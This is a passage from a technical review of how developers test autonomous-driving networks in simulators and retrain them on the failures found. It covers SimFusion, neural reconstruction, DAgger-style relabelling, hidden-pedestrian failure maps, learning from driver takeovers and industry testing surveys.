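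Flaky tests make it hard to tell whether retraining has helped. Suppose a third of a developer's 1,000 tests are flaky, and each flaky test fails at random 20% of the time. The developer runs every test once with the old network and once with the new one. The chance that a flaky test fails the first time and passes the second is 0.2 × 0.8, or 16%. Even if the two networks are identical, about 53 tests will look like fixes and another 53 like regressions. The developer would need to run one of these flaky tests 14 times to have less than a 5% chance of mistaking it for a reliable pass.

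Simulators can also disagree with each other. In 2024, Stocco, Tonella, Biagiola and Riccio published an approach called digital siblings. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes it as a method that searches for failures separately in two simulators and maps the kinds of test each search produced. Testers trust results more when the simulators agree on them.

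Requiring two simulators to agree reduces false alarms but also discards real failures. If their errors are independent, and each raises a false alarm on 20% of safe scenarios and finds 70% of real failures, both will raise a false alarm on only 4% of safe scenarios, but both will find only 49% of real failures. Their errors are unlikely to be fully independent, since both simulators may leave out the same conditions, such as low sun.

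### SimFusion: choosing between a cheap and a costly simulator

*SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for saving time rather than removing false alarms. It pairs a fast simulator with a slower one, and treats the slower one's results as correct. The fast simulators give the driving system the true positions of other road users and use a simple model of how the car moves. The slower ones, CARLA and BeamNG, simulate the car's physics in more detail, and CARLA also simulates its sensors. In these experiments, the fast simulators ran 1.8 to 4 times as fast as the slower ones.

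SimFusion works in four steps:

1. It runs a sample of scenarios in both simulators and records whether they agree on pass or fail.
2. It trains a classifier to predict agreement from the scenario's parameters, such as the car's speed and the pedestrian's distance.
3. During an evolutionary search, it uses the cheap simulator only if the predicted probability of agreement is above 0.8. Otherwise it uses the costly one.
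4. The researchers run any failure from the cheap simulator again in the costly one and count it only if it recurs.

Sorokin and colleagues tested Autoware Mini, a compact open-source driving system, and FrenetiX, a planner, in simulators that were more and less computationally demanding. The simulators gave the same result in 78.5% of scenarios for Autoware Mini and 62.3% for FrenetiX, but almost all of these matching results were passes. Only 6.5% of Autoware Mini's failures and 9.3% of FrenetiX's failures in the less demanding simulators recurred in the more demanding ones. The less demanding simulators also missed most of the failures that the more demanding ones found. The researchers write that missed failures were more common than false ones, but the rates they report imply the opposite.

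The researchers compared SimFusion with three alternatives. Two used a single simulator throughout. The third used a surrogate, a model that predicts how dangerous a scenario will be and skips the costly run if the prediction is clear enough. With equal time for every method, the average numbers of confirmed failures per search were:

| Scenario | Cheap only | Costly only | Surrogate | SimFusion |
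|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing (3 hours) | 16.7 | 76.2 | 164.0 | 246.8 |
| Car cutting in (2.5 hours) | 0 | 128.7 | 87.7 | 177.3 |
| Highway lane change (6 hours) | 6.2 | 16.2 | 36.5 | 43.8 |

Across the three scenarios, SimFusion found 2.1 times as many failures as the more compute-intensive simulator alone, with 31% fewer runs of that simulator. But much of the gain seems to come from mixing two simulators. SimFusion found only 17% more failures for Autoware Mini, and 22% more for FrenetiX, than a version that replaced the classifier with a random choice. For the highway scenario, that implies random choice found about 36 failures, more than twice as many as the compute-intensive simulator alone.

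The table also leaves out the time needed to collect the training data, which was 7.4 hours for the pedestrian scenario. Spreading that time over six searches raised the time per failure from 44 to 62 seconds. For a single search, it would be about 152 seconds, slightly longer than the 142 seconds for the more compute-intensive simulator alone. Collection time matters to developers who retrain often, because a new network may change where the simulators agree and so require new training data. The study did not test whether the classifier still works after retraining.

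SimFusion also missed failures. The researchers reran a sample of scenarios that the car had passed in the less compute-intensive simulator, this time using the more compute-intensive one. The car failed 20% of the sampled pedestrian scenarios and 16% of the sampled highway scenarios. Both driving systems run on full-size research vehicles, but the researchers did not use those vehicles to check any of the failures.

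### Neural reconstruction from recorded drives

Newer simulators try to close the gap in images by building their scenes from real recordings. Neural reconstruction typically works as follows:

1. A car records a drive, and software works out where each camera was in every frame.
2. A program represents the street in three dimensions. It uses either a network that gives a colour and an opacity for every point, or a very large number of small, partly transparent coloured blobs.
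3. To render a pixel, the program follows a line from the camera into the scene and combines the colours along it.
4. It compares the rendered images with the recorded ones and adjusts the scene until they match. It usually models vehicles separately, so that testers can move them.
5. In a test, the network receives rendered images and chooses a path. A model of the car's movement calculates its new position, and the program renders the next images from there.

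The colour of a pixel in step 3 is

$$C = \sum_i c_i\,\alpha_i \prod_{j<i}(1-\alpha_j)$$

where $c_i$ and $\alpha_i$ are the colour and opacity of the $i$-th point along the line, and the product is the share of light that passes the points in front of it. If the line passes through haze with an opacity of 0.1 and then reaches a van with an opacity of 0.9, the haze supplies 10% of the colour, the van 81% and whatever lies behind it 9%.

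The result can look very realistic near the recorded path. A common way to measure its accuracy is to leave some recorded frames out of the fitting and compare the rendered versions with them. But those frames also lie on the path, so this check doesn't measure how good the images are elsewhere. Suppose the program places the edge of a van 12 metres away when it is really at 10. From the original position, the edge appears in the right direction. If the car moves two metres sideways, the edge should shift by 11.3° but shifts by only 9.5°, an error of about 30 centimetres at the van. Surfaces that no camera recorded, such as the far side of the van, are even less accurate, because the program has to fill them in without data. The images are therefore least reliable when a car drifts or swerves, the situations for which testers most need them.

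NeuroNCAP uses reconstructed street scenes to stage possible collisions with stationary, oncoming and crossing vehicles. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues, 2026) reports collision rates in these tests of 28.0% for SparseDrive and 37.5% for DiffusionDrive, both end-to-end driving models. In 95.9% of its collisions, DiffusionDrive had detected the vehicle it hit, which suggests that unrecognisable images did not cause most of the crashes. A real car still might not have crashed, because smaller errors in the images could have affected the planner.

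### Different rankings and replayed traffic

Simulators of this kind do not always agree on which model drives best. In Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), *Lao Siji*, the same seven models drove in three of them: AlpaSim, HUGSIM and Odyssey. All three render reconstructed scenes along the path that the model chooses. The models ranked as follows:

| Model | AlpaSim | HUGSIM | Odyssey |
|---|---|---|---|
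| Lao Siji | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| py123d_garage | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| openpilot | 3 | 7 | 6 |
| DrivoR | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| WA-JEPA | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| AutoVLA | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| UniAD | 7 | 4 | 7 |

The rank correlation between AlpaSim and HUGSIM is only about 0.2, though seven models are too few for a firm estimate. The top three models on HUGSIM were almost tied, and the top two on AlpaSim had trained in it. Even so, a developer choosing between openpilot and WA-JEPA would pick a different one depending on the simulator. openpilot is a driver-assistance model in use on real roads, but it completed only 22% of its routes on average in HUGSIM because it often stopped. It also has no way to receive a route, so its low completion rate may not be due to a flaw in the simulator.

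In the AlpaSim tests, the other vehicles replayed their recorded movements. Suppose the human driver travelled at 10 metres per second with another car 15 metres behind, and the network slows to 8. A real driver behind would slow down too, but the replayed car continues at 10 and hits the network's car after 7.5 seconds. AlpaSim penalises only collisions that are the tested car's fault, which should remove many of these false alarms. Replay can also make a network look safer than it is. If a driver in the recording let the original car merge, the replayed car will leave the same gap for a network that merges much more aggressively.

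Realistic images don't guarantee realistic vehicle behaviour either. AlpaSim's controller follows the positions in the model's path with no penalty for steering. Gao and colleagues found that if the path required harder braking than the car could manage, the controller steered instead and spun the car. This happened in 32 of 433 test scenes when they passed the model's path directly to the controller. Adding a layer that set the speed separately avoided the problem. Without that layer, developers might have retrained the network when the fault was in the controller.

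### World models and generated video

A world model can go beyond recorded scenes by generating new video. It takes recent frames and the car's next action, generates the frames that should follow, and uses these as part of its next input. It also generates the other road users, so they can react to the car. But errors can build up as the model continues from its own output, and nothing enforces physical laws, so a pedestrian can slide sideways or a van can disappear when it passes behind a tree. In their 2025 experiment, Lambertenghi and colleagues note that generative methods can add false details and do not correct errors in vehicle dynamics.

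Some video generators give testers more control over the scene. MagicDriveV2 takes the positions and paths of the vehicles as input and produces matching images for six cameras. A separate program can keep the movements physically possible, although the images may not follow them exactly. Challenger, a set of tests made with this generator, is open-loop, so it cannot show whether the tested model would have recovered from a mistake.

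Slow video generation is another obstacle to closed-loop testing. Seyam and colleagues report that MagicDriveV2 needs about 1.4 hours on one graphics processor to produce a 5.4-second clip, over 900 times slower than real time. They therefore searched for dangerous scenes without generating video, then rendered only the 50 they selected for each model.

They also note that researchers judge generated driving video almost entirely by image-quality scores such as FID, the Fréchet inception distance. An image-recognition network converts each image into a list of numbers, and FID compares the distributions of these numbers for real and generated images. For a single number, it is

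$$\text{FID} = (\mu_r - \mu_g)^2 + (\sigma_r - \sigma_g)^2$$

where $\mu$ is the mean, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, and $r$ and $g$ stand for real and generated. Shuffling the frames of a video leaves its FID unchanged, so the score cannot detect unnatural movement. A related score, FVD, uses short clips instead of single images and is sensitive to motion. But it also compares whole collections, so one clip in which a van drives through a barrier has little effect on the result.

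For testing, it is more useful to know whether a network drives the same way in generated and real versions of a scene. Developers can check this by generating a video of a drive they have also recorded, with the same movements, and comparing the network's outputs frame by frame. This would at least show whether the generated images change its decisions. The check is harder for rare situations that nobody has recorded, which are the main reason to generate video.

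## Retraining on failures: before-and-after experiments

Developers can also use simulators to produce training data from the failures they find. Several groups published before-and-after experiments on this in 2026. One group retrained two planners on only 50 new scenes each and roughly halved their collisions, while another fine-tuned a network on recorded crashes and got no improvement.

### Choices before training starts

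Developers first have to choose which failures to train on. A crash that no driver could have avoided is useless because there is no correct behaviour for the network to learn. Seyam and colleagues at the University of Stuttgart and Mercedes-Benz discarded 15% of their generated scenes for this reason.

Each remaining scene needs a label, the path the car should have taken, because a recording of the crash shows only the wrong path. Seyam and colleagues retrained DiffusionDrive on the same scenes with three kinds of label. Before retraining, it collided in 37.5% of its tests. Paths from a generative model reduced that to 34.3%, full braking to 33.1% and calculated escape paths to 30.8%. Braking did almost as well as the escape paths, probably because each scene had only one dangerous vehicle and stopping usually avoided it.

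Developers must also decide how much ordinary driving to mix in. If they train only on failures, the weights shift to suit those scenes and the network may get worse at everything else, which researchers call forgetting. Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, measured this with a model called ReCogDrive. They trained it on scenes in which a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked vehicle, and varied the share of ordinary driving in the training data:

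| Ordinary driving in the mix | Collision-free rate | Error on ordinary driving |
|---|---|---|
| Not retrained | 0.390 | – |
| 0% | 0.796 | +41.3% |
| 50% | 0.767 | +4.3% |
| 67% | 0.744 | +4.6% |
| 80% | 0.751 | +5.4% |

Using ordinary driving for half the data prevented most of the forgetting and only slightly reduced the improvement. The results in the last three rows are too close to show which share of ordinary driving is best.

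Researchers also choose which weights to change. Freezing the perception layers protects the network's ability to recognise objects and reduces the computation needed for training, but retraining then cannot fix a failure that began in those layers.

Finally, developers should keep some scenarios sealed until the end. Suppose they train 20 versions that are all equally good, each with a true pass rate of 70%, and test them on 200 scenarios. Chance alone gives each result a standard error of

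$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{200}} \approx 3.2 \text{ percentage points}$$

If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 76% on average, an apparent gain of six points due entirely to selection. That version would score about 70% on a sealed set that wasn't used to choose it.

### Labelling the situations a network drives into

In 2011, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a way to give networks the off-course examples that human recordings lack. It is called dataset aggregation, or DAgger:

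1. Developers train a network on recordings of an expert driver.
2. They let the network drive and save the situations that it gets into.
3. The expert labels each situation with what the car should do from there.
4. They add these examples to the earlier data, retrain the network and let it drive again.

Da Col, Igl and colleagues (2026), in *OPTED*, write the aim as

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_{\pi_\theta}}\left[\ell\left(\pi_\theta(o(s)),\, y^*(s)\right)\right]$$

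Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $o(s)$ is what its sensors capture in situation $s$, $\pi_\theta(o(s))$ is its output and $y^*(s)$ is the expert's answer. The loss $\ell$ measures the difference between the network's output and the expert's answer. DAgger averages this loss over $d_{\pi_\theta}$, the situations that the network itself reaches. These change whenever the weights change, so developers have to repeat the loop. Ordinary imitation learning uses the same formula but averages over situations that the human driver reached.

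The expert has to label thousands of situations, which is tedious for a person and hard to do well without feeling the car move. Recent studies use programs instead. Da Col and colleagues trained a separate driving program by trial and error in a simple simulator without images. It receives the map and the true positions of all vehicles, so it can drive well without having to interpret a picture. They then used it to label situations that two camera-based models had driven into:

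| Model and added training | Distance from human path | Driving score |
|---|---|---|
| LTFv6, none | 4.34 m | 26.5% |
| LTFv6, human recordings | 0.60 m | 12.8% |
| LTFv6, its own situations | 1.67 m | 41.8% |
| VaVAM, none | 6.78 m | 3.9% |
| VaVAM, human recordings | 4.43 m | 25.2% |
| VaVAM, its own situations | 6.20 m | 37.1% |

The distances come from open-loop tests and the scores from closed-loop tests. Further training to imitate human recordings brought LTFv6 much closer to the human path but halved its driving score. The same training helped VaVAM, but DAgger-style training gave both models a better score than imitation did.

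The score does not show that LTFv6 caused a collision in more scenes after the DAgger-style training (23.4%, up from 10.2%). This may be because it drove far enough to meet traffic it had never reached before, but a developer would want to check that before releasing the model.

An expert with perfect information can also give labels that the network cannot learn. If the expert brakes for a pedestrian who is still hidden behind a van, nothing in the camera image explains the braking, and the network may learn to brake for vans.

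### Fifty scenes aimed at one planner

Seyam and colleagues generated failures for particular planners and chose labels that avoided those failures. In NeuroNCAP's street scenes, DiffusionDrive had detected the other vehicle in 95.9% of its collisions, and SparseDrive in 95.8%. The team therefore froze perception and retrained only layers in the planning head, the last part of the network, which chooses the path.

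A vehicle counted as detected if the model found it in at least half of the cases where it was 5 to 35 metres away, so some detections may have been intermittent. Even with a stricter threshold of 70%, DiffusionDrive had detected the vehicle in 89.3% of its collisions. DiffusionDrive crashed in about 7% of tests with a stationary vehicle, 57% with an oncoming one and 50% with one from the side.

To find attacks, the researchers needed to know how a small change in another vehicle's movement would alter the planner's path. The planner takes images as input, and rendering video for every small change would have been far too slow. They worked around this in four steps:

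1. They copied the planning head, froze the copy and trained a small network to feed it the true positions of vehicles instead of images.
2. They adjusted the attacking vehicle's steering and acceleration to bring it towards the path that the copy planned, while the copy kept replanning in response. The search also had to try different approach angles and timings, so that it wouldn't keep finding the same crash.
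3. With the attacker's movements fixed, a program looked for an escape path that cleared it by at least four metres after a one-second reaction delay. Scenes without such a path were the 15% that the team discarded.
4. They rendered 50 scenes per planner as video, with the widest escape as the label, and mixed them with ordinary driving. The new scenes made up about 13.6% of the training samples.

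The search took about 30 hours of graphics-processor time for each planner and the rendering about 70. The researchers trained each planner three times and compared the average collision rates with those from other kinds of training scene:

| Added scenes | SparseDrive | DiffusionDrive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 37.5% |
| Recovery from off-course positions | 23.8% | 34.7% |
| Scripted dangerous vehicles | 17.9% | 34.3% |
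| Near misses, with the recorded human path | 19.1% | 38.8% |
| Attacks on the other planner | 15.7% | 30.8% |
| Attacks on the same planner | 12.2% | 19.2% |

Both planners improved most when trained on scenes aimed at their own weaknesses. The choice of scenes mattered much more for DiffusionDrive, which improved by 18.3 points with its own scenes but only 6.7 with SparseDrive's. SparseDrive improved by 15.8 points with its own scenes and 12.3 with DiffusionDrive's. Differences between the attacks may partly explain this, as those on DiffusionDrive were mostly vehicles cutting in, while those on SparseDrive also included head-on approaches and vehicles braking in front.

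For DiffusionDrive, scenes aimed at SparseDrive worked no better than scripted scenes with calculated escape paths. Both gave 30.8%, which matters to anyone who hopes to reuse a library of failures. The scripted row in the table shows 34.3% because those scenes used labels from the generative model instead. Part of the advantage over scripted scenes therefore came from better labels, not better attacks.

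The copies of the planning heads were also imperfect. When the researchers showed the finished videos to the original planners, SparseDrive hit the attacker in 32 of its 50 scenes and DiffusionDrive in 26. The other scenes were not failures for the original planners, although training on them may still have taught the planners to leave more room.

Retraining changed ordinary driving little. On recorded nuScenes drives, collision rates stayed below 0.1% for both planners, though SparseDrive's paths ended up about 10% further from the human drivers' paths. The improvement was uneven. In tests with oncoming vehicles, SparseDrive scored higher after training on scripted scenes or near misses than after training on scenes that targeted it. The team's scenes contained no pedestrians or cyclists and only one dangerous vehicle each, so it is unclear how well the method would work on a crowded street.

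### A failure map for hidden pedestrians

Luo and colleagues, mostly from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, ran an experiment that closely resembles the example of the van and the pedestrian. They inserted a parked vehicle and a pedestrian into 140 street scenes reconstructed from nuScenes recordings. They used 100 scenes for training, 20 for choosing between versions and 20 for a sealed test. Each set of 20 scenes provided 200 scenarios.

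Each scenario had a paired control with the same street and parked vehicle but no pedestrian. A car that stops in both has not learned to respond to pedestrians.

The researchers graded the scenarios by the time $d$ until the car would reach the pedestrian's path, counted from when she first becomes visible. The car is travelling at 4 metres per second, so it has $4d$ metres left. It covers 2 metres during a half-second reaction delay and should stop 1 metre short, so it needs to slow by

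$$a = \frac{4^2}{2(4d-3)} = \frac{8}{4d-3} \text{ m/s}^2$$

With two seconds left, gentle braking of 1.6 m/s² is enough. With 1.1 seconds left, the car has to brake at 5.7 m/s².

The researchers divided the scenarios into four levels of difficulty and measured how often the model failed at each, producing a failure map. They then made new scenes for the next round of training in proportion to these failure rates. If a model failed 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% of the scenarios at the four levels, the next 400 scenes would be split into 160, 120, 80 and 40. A minimum weight kept any level from disappearing. The labels came from a rule-based driver that slowed to 4 metres per second before every parked vehicle, then braked if a pedestrian appeared.

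The researchers retrained AutoVLA and ReCogDrive, two vision-language-action models, which combine a model trained on images and text with one that outputs a path. They also retrained LAW, a planner without a language model. The sealed test gave these results before and after five rounds:

| | AutoVLA | ReCogDrive | LAW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path avoids the pedestrian | 0.261 → 0.579 | 0.390 → 0.765 | 0.967 → 0.791 |
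| Slows before she is visible | 0.100 → 0.575 | 0.297 → 0.631 | 1.000 → 0.872 |
| Brakes more once she appears | 0.090 → 0.115 | 0.045 → 0.185 | 0.035 → 0.550 |
| Progress in the control scenes | 0.751 → 0.914 | 0.884 → 0.733 | 0.113 → 0.872 |

These are open-loop results. The first row is the collision-free rate, the share of checked moments at which the planned path would not have hit the pedestrian. AutoVLA and ReCogDrive improved mainly by slowing down before they reached the parked vehicle. They still reacted weakly to the pedestrian, which would matter if she stepped out where there was no parked vehicle to slow down for. LAW's high score before training was meaningless because LAW barely moved.

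The failure map seems to have helped, but it is unclear by how much. With the same amount of training, ReCogDrive's collision-free rate was 0.691 with equal numbers of scenes at every level, 0.723 with a map that stayed fixed after the first round, and 0.751 with a map updated every round. The 95% interval for the last figure (0.715 to 0.787) includes 0.723, so the benefit of updating the map could be due to chance.

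### Why the best score came from the worst driver

Removing the control scenes from ReCogDrive's training data raised its collision-free rate from 0.751 to 0.944. Nearly all the remaining scenes with an inserted vehicle also had a pedestrian, so the model could do well by braking for every inserted vehicle. But in the control tests, its progress fell from 0.669 to 0.224 of the distance the rule-based driver covered.

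Only the progress score made the fault obvious. The researchers' specific measure of unnecessary braking rose from 0.003 to 0.050, still below the limit of 0.10 that they had set for accepting a version. That measure compares speeds only over the first half second of each planned path, so it doesn't detect a plan to slow down a little later.

### From open-loop gains to closed-loop driving

The same open-loop training had opposite effects once two of the models were driving. In 163 closed-loop scenarios, the share that ended in a collision with the pedestrian was:

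| | Before retraining | After open-loop training | After closed-loop training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.356 | 0.749 | 0.123 |
| ReCogDrive | 0.436 | 0.098 | 0.049 |
| LAW | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.018 |

Luo and colleagues did not test why AutoVLA's collisions doubled, but their other results suggest an explanation. The open-loop training used images from the rule-based driver's route, where the car was always in the right place and at the right speed. AutoVLA learned to slow down in those conditions but hardly learned to brake when the pedestrian appeared. When AutoVLA itself was driving, it could arrive too fast and then fail to brake in time. It also made slightly more progress in the control scenes than before, so it had probably become somewhat less cautious.

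The closed-loop stage supports this explanation. It used DAgger, with the rule-based driver labelling the situations that each model had driven into, and reduced AutoVLA's collisions to 0.123. But this stage also added more training, so the type of data may not explain all of the reduction.

The team then had three versions of ReCogDrive control the speed of a full-size van on a closed track while a rope pulled a child-sized dummy out from behind a parked vehicle. The original model passed safely in one of five attempts and the version with open-loop training in four. On average, the retrained model was driving at 2.87 metres per second instead of 3.98 when the dummy appeared, but no version brought the van to a complete stop.

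These numbers are very small. If the two versions were equally good and passed five times in total, a version chosen in advance would get at least four of those passes about 10% of the time. The version with closed-loop training passed only twice, although it had been the best of the three in the simulator. The researchers think it may have learned to plan the first half second well at the expense of the rest of the path, because the simulator carried out only that part of each plan before switching to a new one.

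### What a second skill cost the first

Luo and colleagues next taught AutoVLA and ReCogDrive to stop and give way at stop signs. They started either from the original models or from those that had learned about hidden pedestrians:

| | AutoVLA | ReCogDrive |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at the line, trained from the original model | 0.897 | 0.667 |
| Stops at the line, trained from the pedestrian model | 0.599 | 0.358 |
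| Pedestrian collision-free rate before → after | 0.579 → 0.569 | 0.765 → 0.733 |

Both models kept most of the first skill, though ReCogDrive's pedestrian score dropped to 0.669 halfway through before partly recovering. They learned the second skill less well, which was the larger problem. Half of the generated training data was pedestrian scenes, included to prevent forgetting, and this left less data for stop signs. A production network has to handle hundreds of kinds of situation, and developers who replay examples of all of them will face a much harder version of this trade-off.

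The stop-sign result is also less certain than its three decimal places suggest, because the sealed test had only two intersections where the car had to stop, with ten separate approaches in total.

### Added data that did not help

In some experiments, more data brought little benefit. Koran, Sinodinos and colleagues (2026), in *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets*, recorded crashes by TransFuser++, an end-to-end model, in CARLA. Their training set contained 1,044 ten-second crash clips and many more clips of normal driving. They fine-tuned the model on this set and tested it on 20 long routes in a town it had not trained in. Its average driving score fell from 4.442 to 4.380 out of 100, and its collisions per kilometre rose from 1.65 to 1.73.

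With three runs each, differences this small could be due to chance, but there was clearly no large improvement. One possible reason is that crash videos show a network what danger looks like but, unlike the labels in the Mercedes-Benz study, not how to escape it.

The driving model's score improved to 5.069 when the researchers added a second network that estimated collision risk from recent video and passed its estimate to the driving model. A simpler version of the second network, which rated each clip as a whole, left the score at 4.440. The better version rated short pieces of each clip, so its warnings were more closely tied to the moment of danger.

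This risk detector is itself a perception network, and retraining improved it. The researchers measured how often it scored a crash clip above a normal one, where guessing would give 0.5. When they trained only small layers on top of a frozen network that had learned from real video, the result in the unfamiliar CARLA town was 0.522. It rose to 0.655 when they also fine-tuned the underlying network on simulated images, and to 0.672 with the short pieces. Freezing perception worked in the Mercedes-Benz study because those planners could already recognise the other vehicles, but here the simulated images looked too different from what the frozen network had learned.

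Gao and colleagues give the most detailed account of which added data helped and which didn't. They adapted openpilot, which could follow a lane but could not follow a route or turn at intersections. They froze its vision network and trained about 5% of the weights, first on human recordings and then in five rounds of DAgger in reconstructed scenes. They scored the model's driving in each of 433 scenes from 0 to 1, giving 0 if it left the road or route or caused a collision. The average score rose from 0.377 to 0.766 after training on the human recordings, and to 0.908 after the DAgger rounds.

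Most of the DAgger improvement came in the first two rounds, and the fifth had no measurable effect. The researchers also trained versions with one ingredient removed or added:

| Change to the training data | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Without situations where the model had to correct its own drift | −0.117 |
| Without human recordings seen from artificially shifted positions | −0.063 |
| Without situations that had a penalty for poor clearance but no target path | −0.008, within chance |
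| With direct imitation of the human drivers in the training scenes | −0.071 |

The last row comes from an earlier version of the model. A human recording can be a bad label for a car that has left the human's path, because it shows the right action for another place and time. Longer training on human recordings reduced the open-loop error but added more collisions and road departures than any other variant the researchers tried.

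None of this training made the model better at avoiding the vehicle in front. The model caused front collisions in 15 of the 433 scenes both before and after the DAgger rounds. The labels corrected its steering and sometimes raised its speed, but never lowered it. A hand-written speed rule prevented most front collisions, and when the researchers removed it, the number of scenes with one rose to 76. Developers who saw only the overall score might conclude that the model had become safer, when it had mainly become better at turning and staying on its route.

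### Learning from drivers who take over

Customers' cars provide another kind of failure data. When a driver takes over from a driver-assistance system, the car can save a recording of what happened before and after. *Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used 11,162 such recordings from cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai.

The obvious method, training the network to copy what the driver did, can teach it mistakes because drivers often intervene late. Suppose a car is approaching a pedestrian at 10 metres per second and the driver brakes one second late. The recording then shows the car driving another 10 metres towards the pedestrian, and a network that imitates it will learn to do the same. Other takeovers are unnecessary, and a network that copies them learns to abandon a good plan.

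Ren and colleagues tried to repair the labels before training. For each moment, they made five copies of the driver's correction that started 0.5 to 2.5 seconds earlier. They added the 32 paths that the car's model had considered and random variations of them. A separate network, trained on normal driving and on which paths had led to takeovers, scored all these paths. The researchers replaced the recorded path only in the six seconds before a takeover, and only if an alternative scored clearly higher. This changed about a third of the labels in that period. They then retrained only the layers that propose and choose paths.

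They tested the versions in 587 simulated scenes, which they had reconstructed from other takeovers:

| Version | Scenes passed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 416 | 70.87% |
| Copied the drivers directly | 442 | 75.30% |
| Trained on the repaired labels | 479 | 81.60% |

Copying the drivers improved the overall result but made the model slightly worse when other cars cut in and when it had to pass an obstacle despite oncoming traffic. The model retrained on repaired labels improved in all five categories. When the researchers removed the limits on replacing labels, they replaced 78% of them and the success rate fell by about two points.

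All the test scenes came from takeovers, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary driving. The other vehicles replayed their recorded movements and did not react to the car. The method still suits a carmaker well, because customers keep supplying new failures at almost no cost.

### Weaknesses that the experiments share

Each of these experiments covers one to three driving models. That is a serious limitation because the same training made AutoVLA much worse in closed-loop tests and ReCogDrive much better. Most of the experiments also come from recent preprints, so other groups have had little time to repeat them.

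The test scenes often resemble the training scenes. Luo and colleagues used different streets for their sealed test, but the same script, collection of pedestrians and type of parked vehicle. Seyam and colleagues took both their training and test scenes from nuScenes, although they rendered the two sets with different methods. The overlap is milder than in DeepTest's retraining experiment, where almost identical frames appeared in the training and test sets. Still, neither Luo's nor Seyam's result shows how a network would handle a child running after a ball or a cyclist.

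Gao and colleagues offer some evidence that improvements can carry over to a simulator the model has not trained in. Their model's score also rose from 0.182 to 0.460 in one such simulator, HUGSIM. But they had used their own 433-scene test to choose between versions of the model, so it was not an independent test of the final one, and 68 of the 100 routes in a third simulator shared recordings with the training data.

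The experiments usually tested less rigorously for forgetting than for improvement. The Wisconsin and Mercedes-Benz teams measured ordinary driving mainly by open-loop error on recordings, which is a poor predictor of how a network drives.

### Comparing the old and new versions

Developers commonly compare versions with a regression suite, a fixed set of scenarios that every new version has to pass. It should include past failures and a broad sample of situations that earlier versions handled well. A suite is easy to repeat, and its results stay comparable as long as it doesn't change. But developers gradually fit their networks to it, as they would to any test they use to choose between versions.

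The comparison is most informative when both versions drive the same scenarios, so that developers can count fixes and regressions separately. Suppose a new version passes ten more scenarios out of 1,000 than the old one. If it fixed ten and broke none, chance is an unlikely explanation, because ten changes between equally good versions would all go the same way only about 0.2% of the time. If it fixed 30 and broke 20, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 20% of the time. The first result is therefore much better evidence of an improvement, provided that the tests aren't flaky.

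Training also adds randomness. Gao and colleagues trained their final model three times on the same data from different random starting points, and got scores of 0.908, 0.912 and 0.902. They treated a difference between two training methods as real only if it exceeded 0.020 with three training runs per method, or 0.034 with one. Repeated training shows whether a method tends to work, but a carmaker releases one particular set of weights and has to test that set for regressions.

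A search like CoCoMagic's can find regressions in situations that a fixed suite leaves out. If the old network stopped for pedestrians beside both vans and lorries, but the new one does worse beside lorries, a suite with only vans would miss the regression. A search that varies the parked vehicle and looks for disagreement between the two versions would have a good chance of finding it.

Developers still have to decide which version was right in each disagreement and how much the difference matters. This kind of search favours situations where the versions differ, so finding ten regressions and five fixes doesn't mean the new version is worse in traffic. To find out whether it is, developers have to estimate how common each situation is or measure the failure rate on the road, which could take 20 million miles for an event that happens once per million miles.

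## What engineers say about testing in their companies

Most of the retraining experiments came from research groups that could choose their own models, scenes and simulators, but engineers at a carmaker must work with the recordings, tools and deadlines they already have. Researchers have asked such engineers how they test and what they lack, and in 2026 one group also asked the engineers what they thought of the research methods.

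### Testing practice in 2022

Lou, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, interviewed ten developers from ten companies and used the answers to design a survey. They sent it to 1,978 people and received 100 complete responses. Of the respondents, 54% worked in research institutes and 43% at technology companies or traditional carmakers, so the survey describes researchers' habits at least as much as companies'. It found seven common practices:

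1. Most respondents (69%) and all ten interviewees worked on modular systems.
2. Developers tested networks on short, labelled clips of recorded driving, often with data from several sensors.
3. They judged perception by specialised measures as well as accuracy, such as whether the detected lane lines stayed consistent from frame to frame.
4. They took scenarios mainly from ordinary traffic (80%), driving experience (57%) and public datasets (54%), and less often from traffic law (40%) or accident reports (23%).
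5. They considered road testing essential, but only 8% had driven more than 100,000 kilometres.
6. On the road they measured the whole system, including passengers' comfort and the delay before the car reacts.
7. They used simulators (87%) to supplement road tests, particularly to check new versions of the software.

Respondents also rated four needs that had come up in the interviews. The researchers compared these with 42 papers on testing from software engineering journals and conferences. Some papers count towards more than one need:

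| Need | Rated important or very important | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling driving data | 68% | 1 |
| Finding rare and unexpected situations | 63% | 26 |
| Building complex scenarios in simulators | 51% | 2 |
| Speeding up tests | 48% | 5 |

Engineers wanted help with rare situations. One developer's team found out only while driving on California highways that its system had trouble with lane lines at sunset. They rated help with labelling even higher, because people still did much of it by hand. Lou and colleagues note that other research fields had produced some labelling tools, so the gap was probably smaller than the table suggests. Building scenarios was also slow. In OpenSCENARIO, a standard format for describing traffic to a simulator, a scenario in which one car cuts in front of another took 258 lines of code.

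*Thirty-One Challenges in Testing Automated Vehicles* (Beringhoff, Greenyer and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 13 experts, ten of them from industry. Eleven of the 13 mentioned that an automated car may avoid the situation a test is meant to create. For example, engineers may want to see how the car reacts when another vehicle cuts in 10 metres ahead. If the car slows down early, the gap may be 20 metres when the other vehicle cuts in, and the run doesn't test a close cut-in. With an ordinary car, the test driver could have driven closer.

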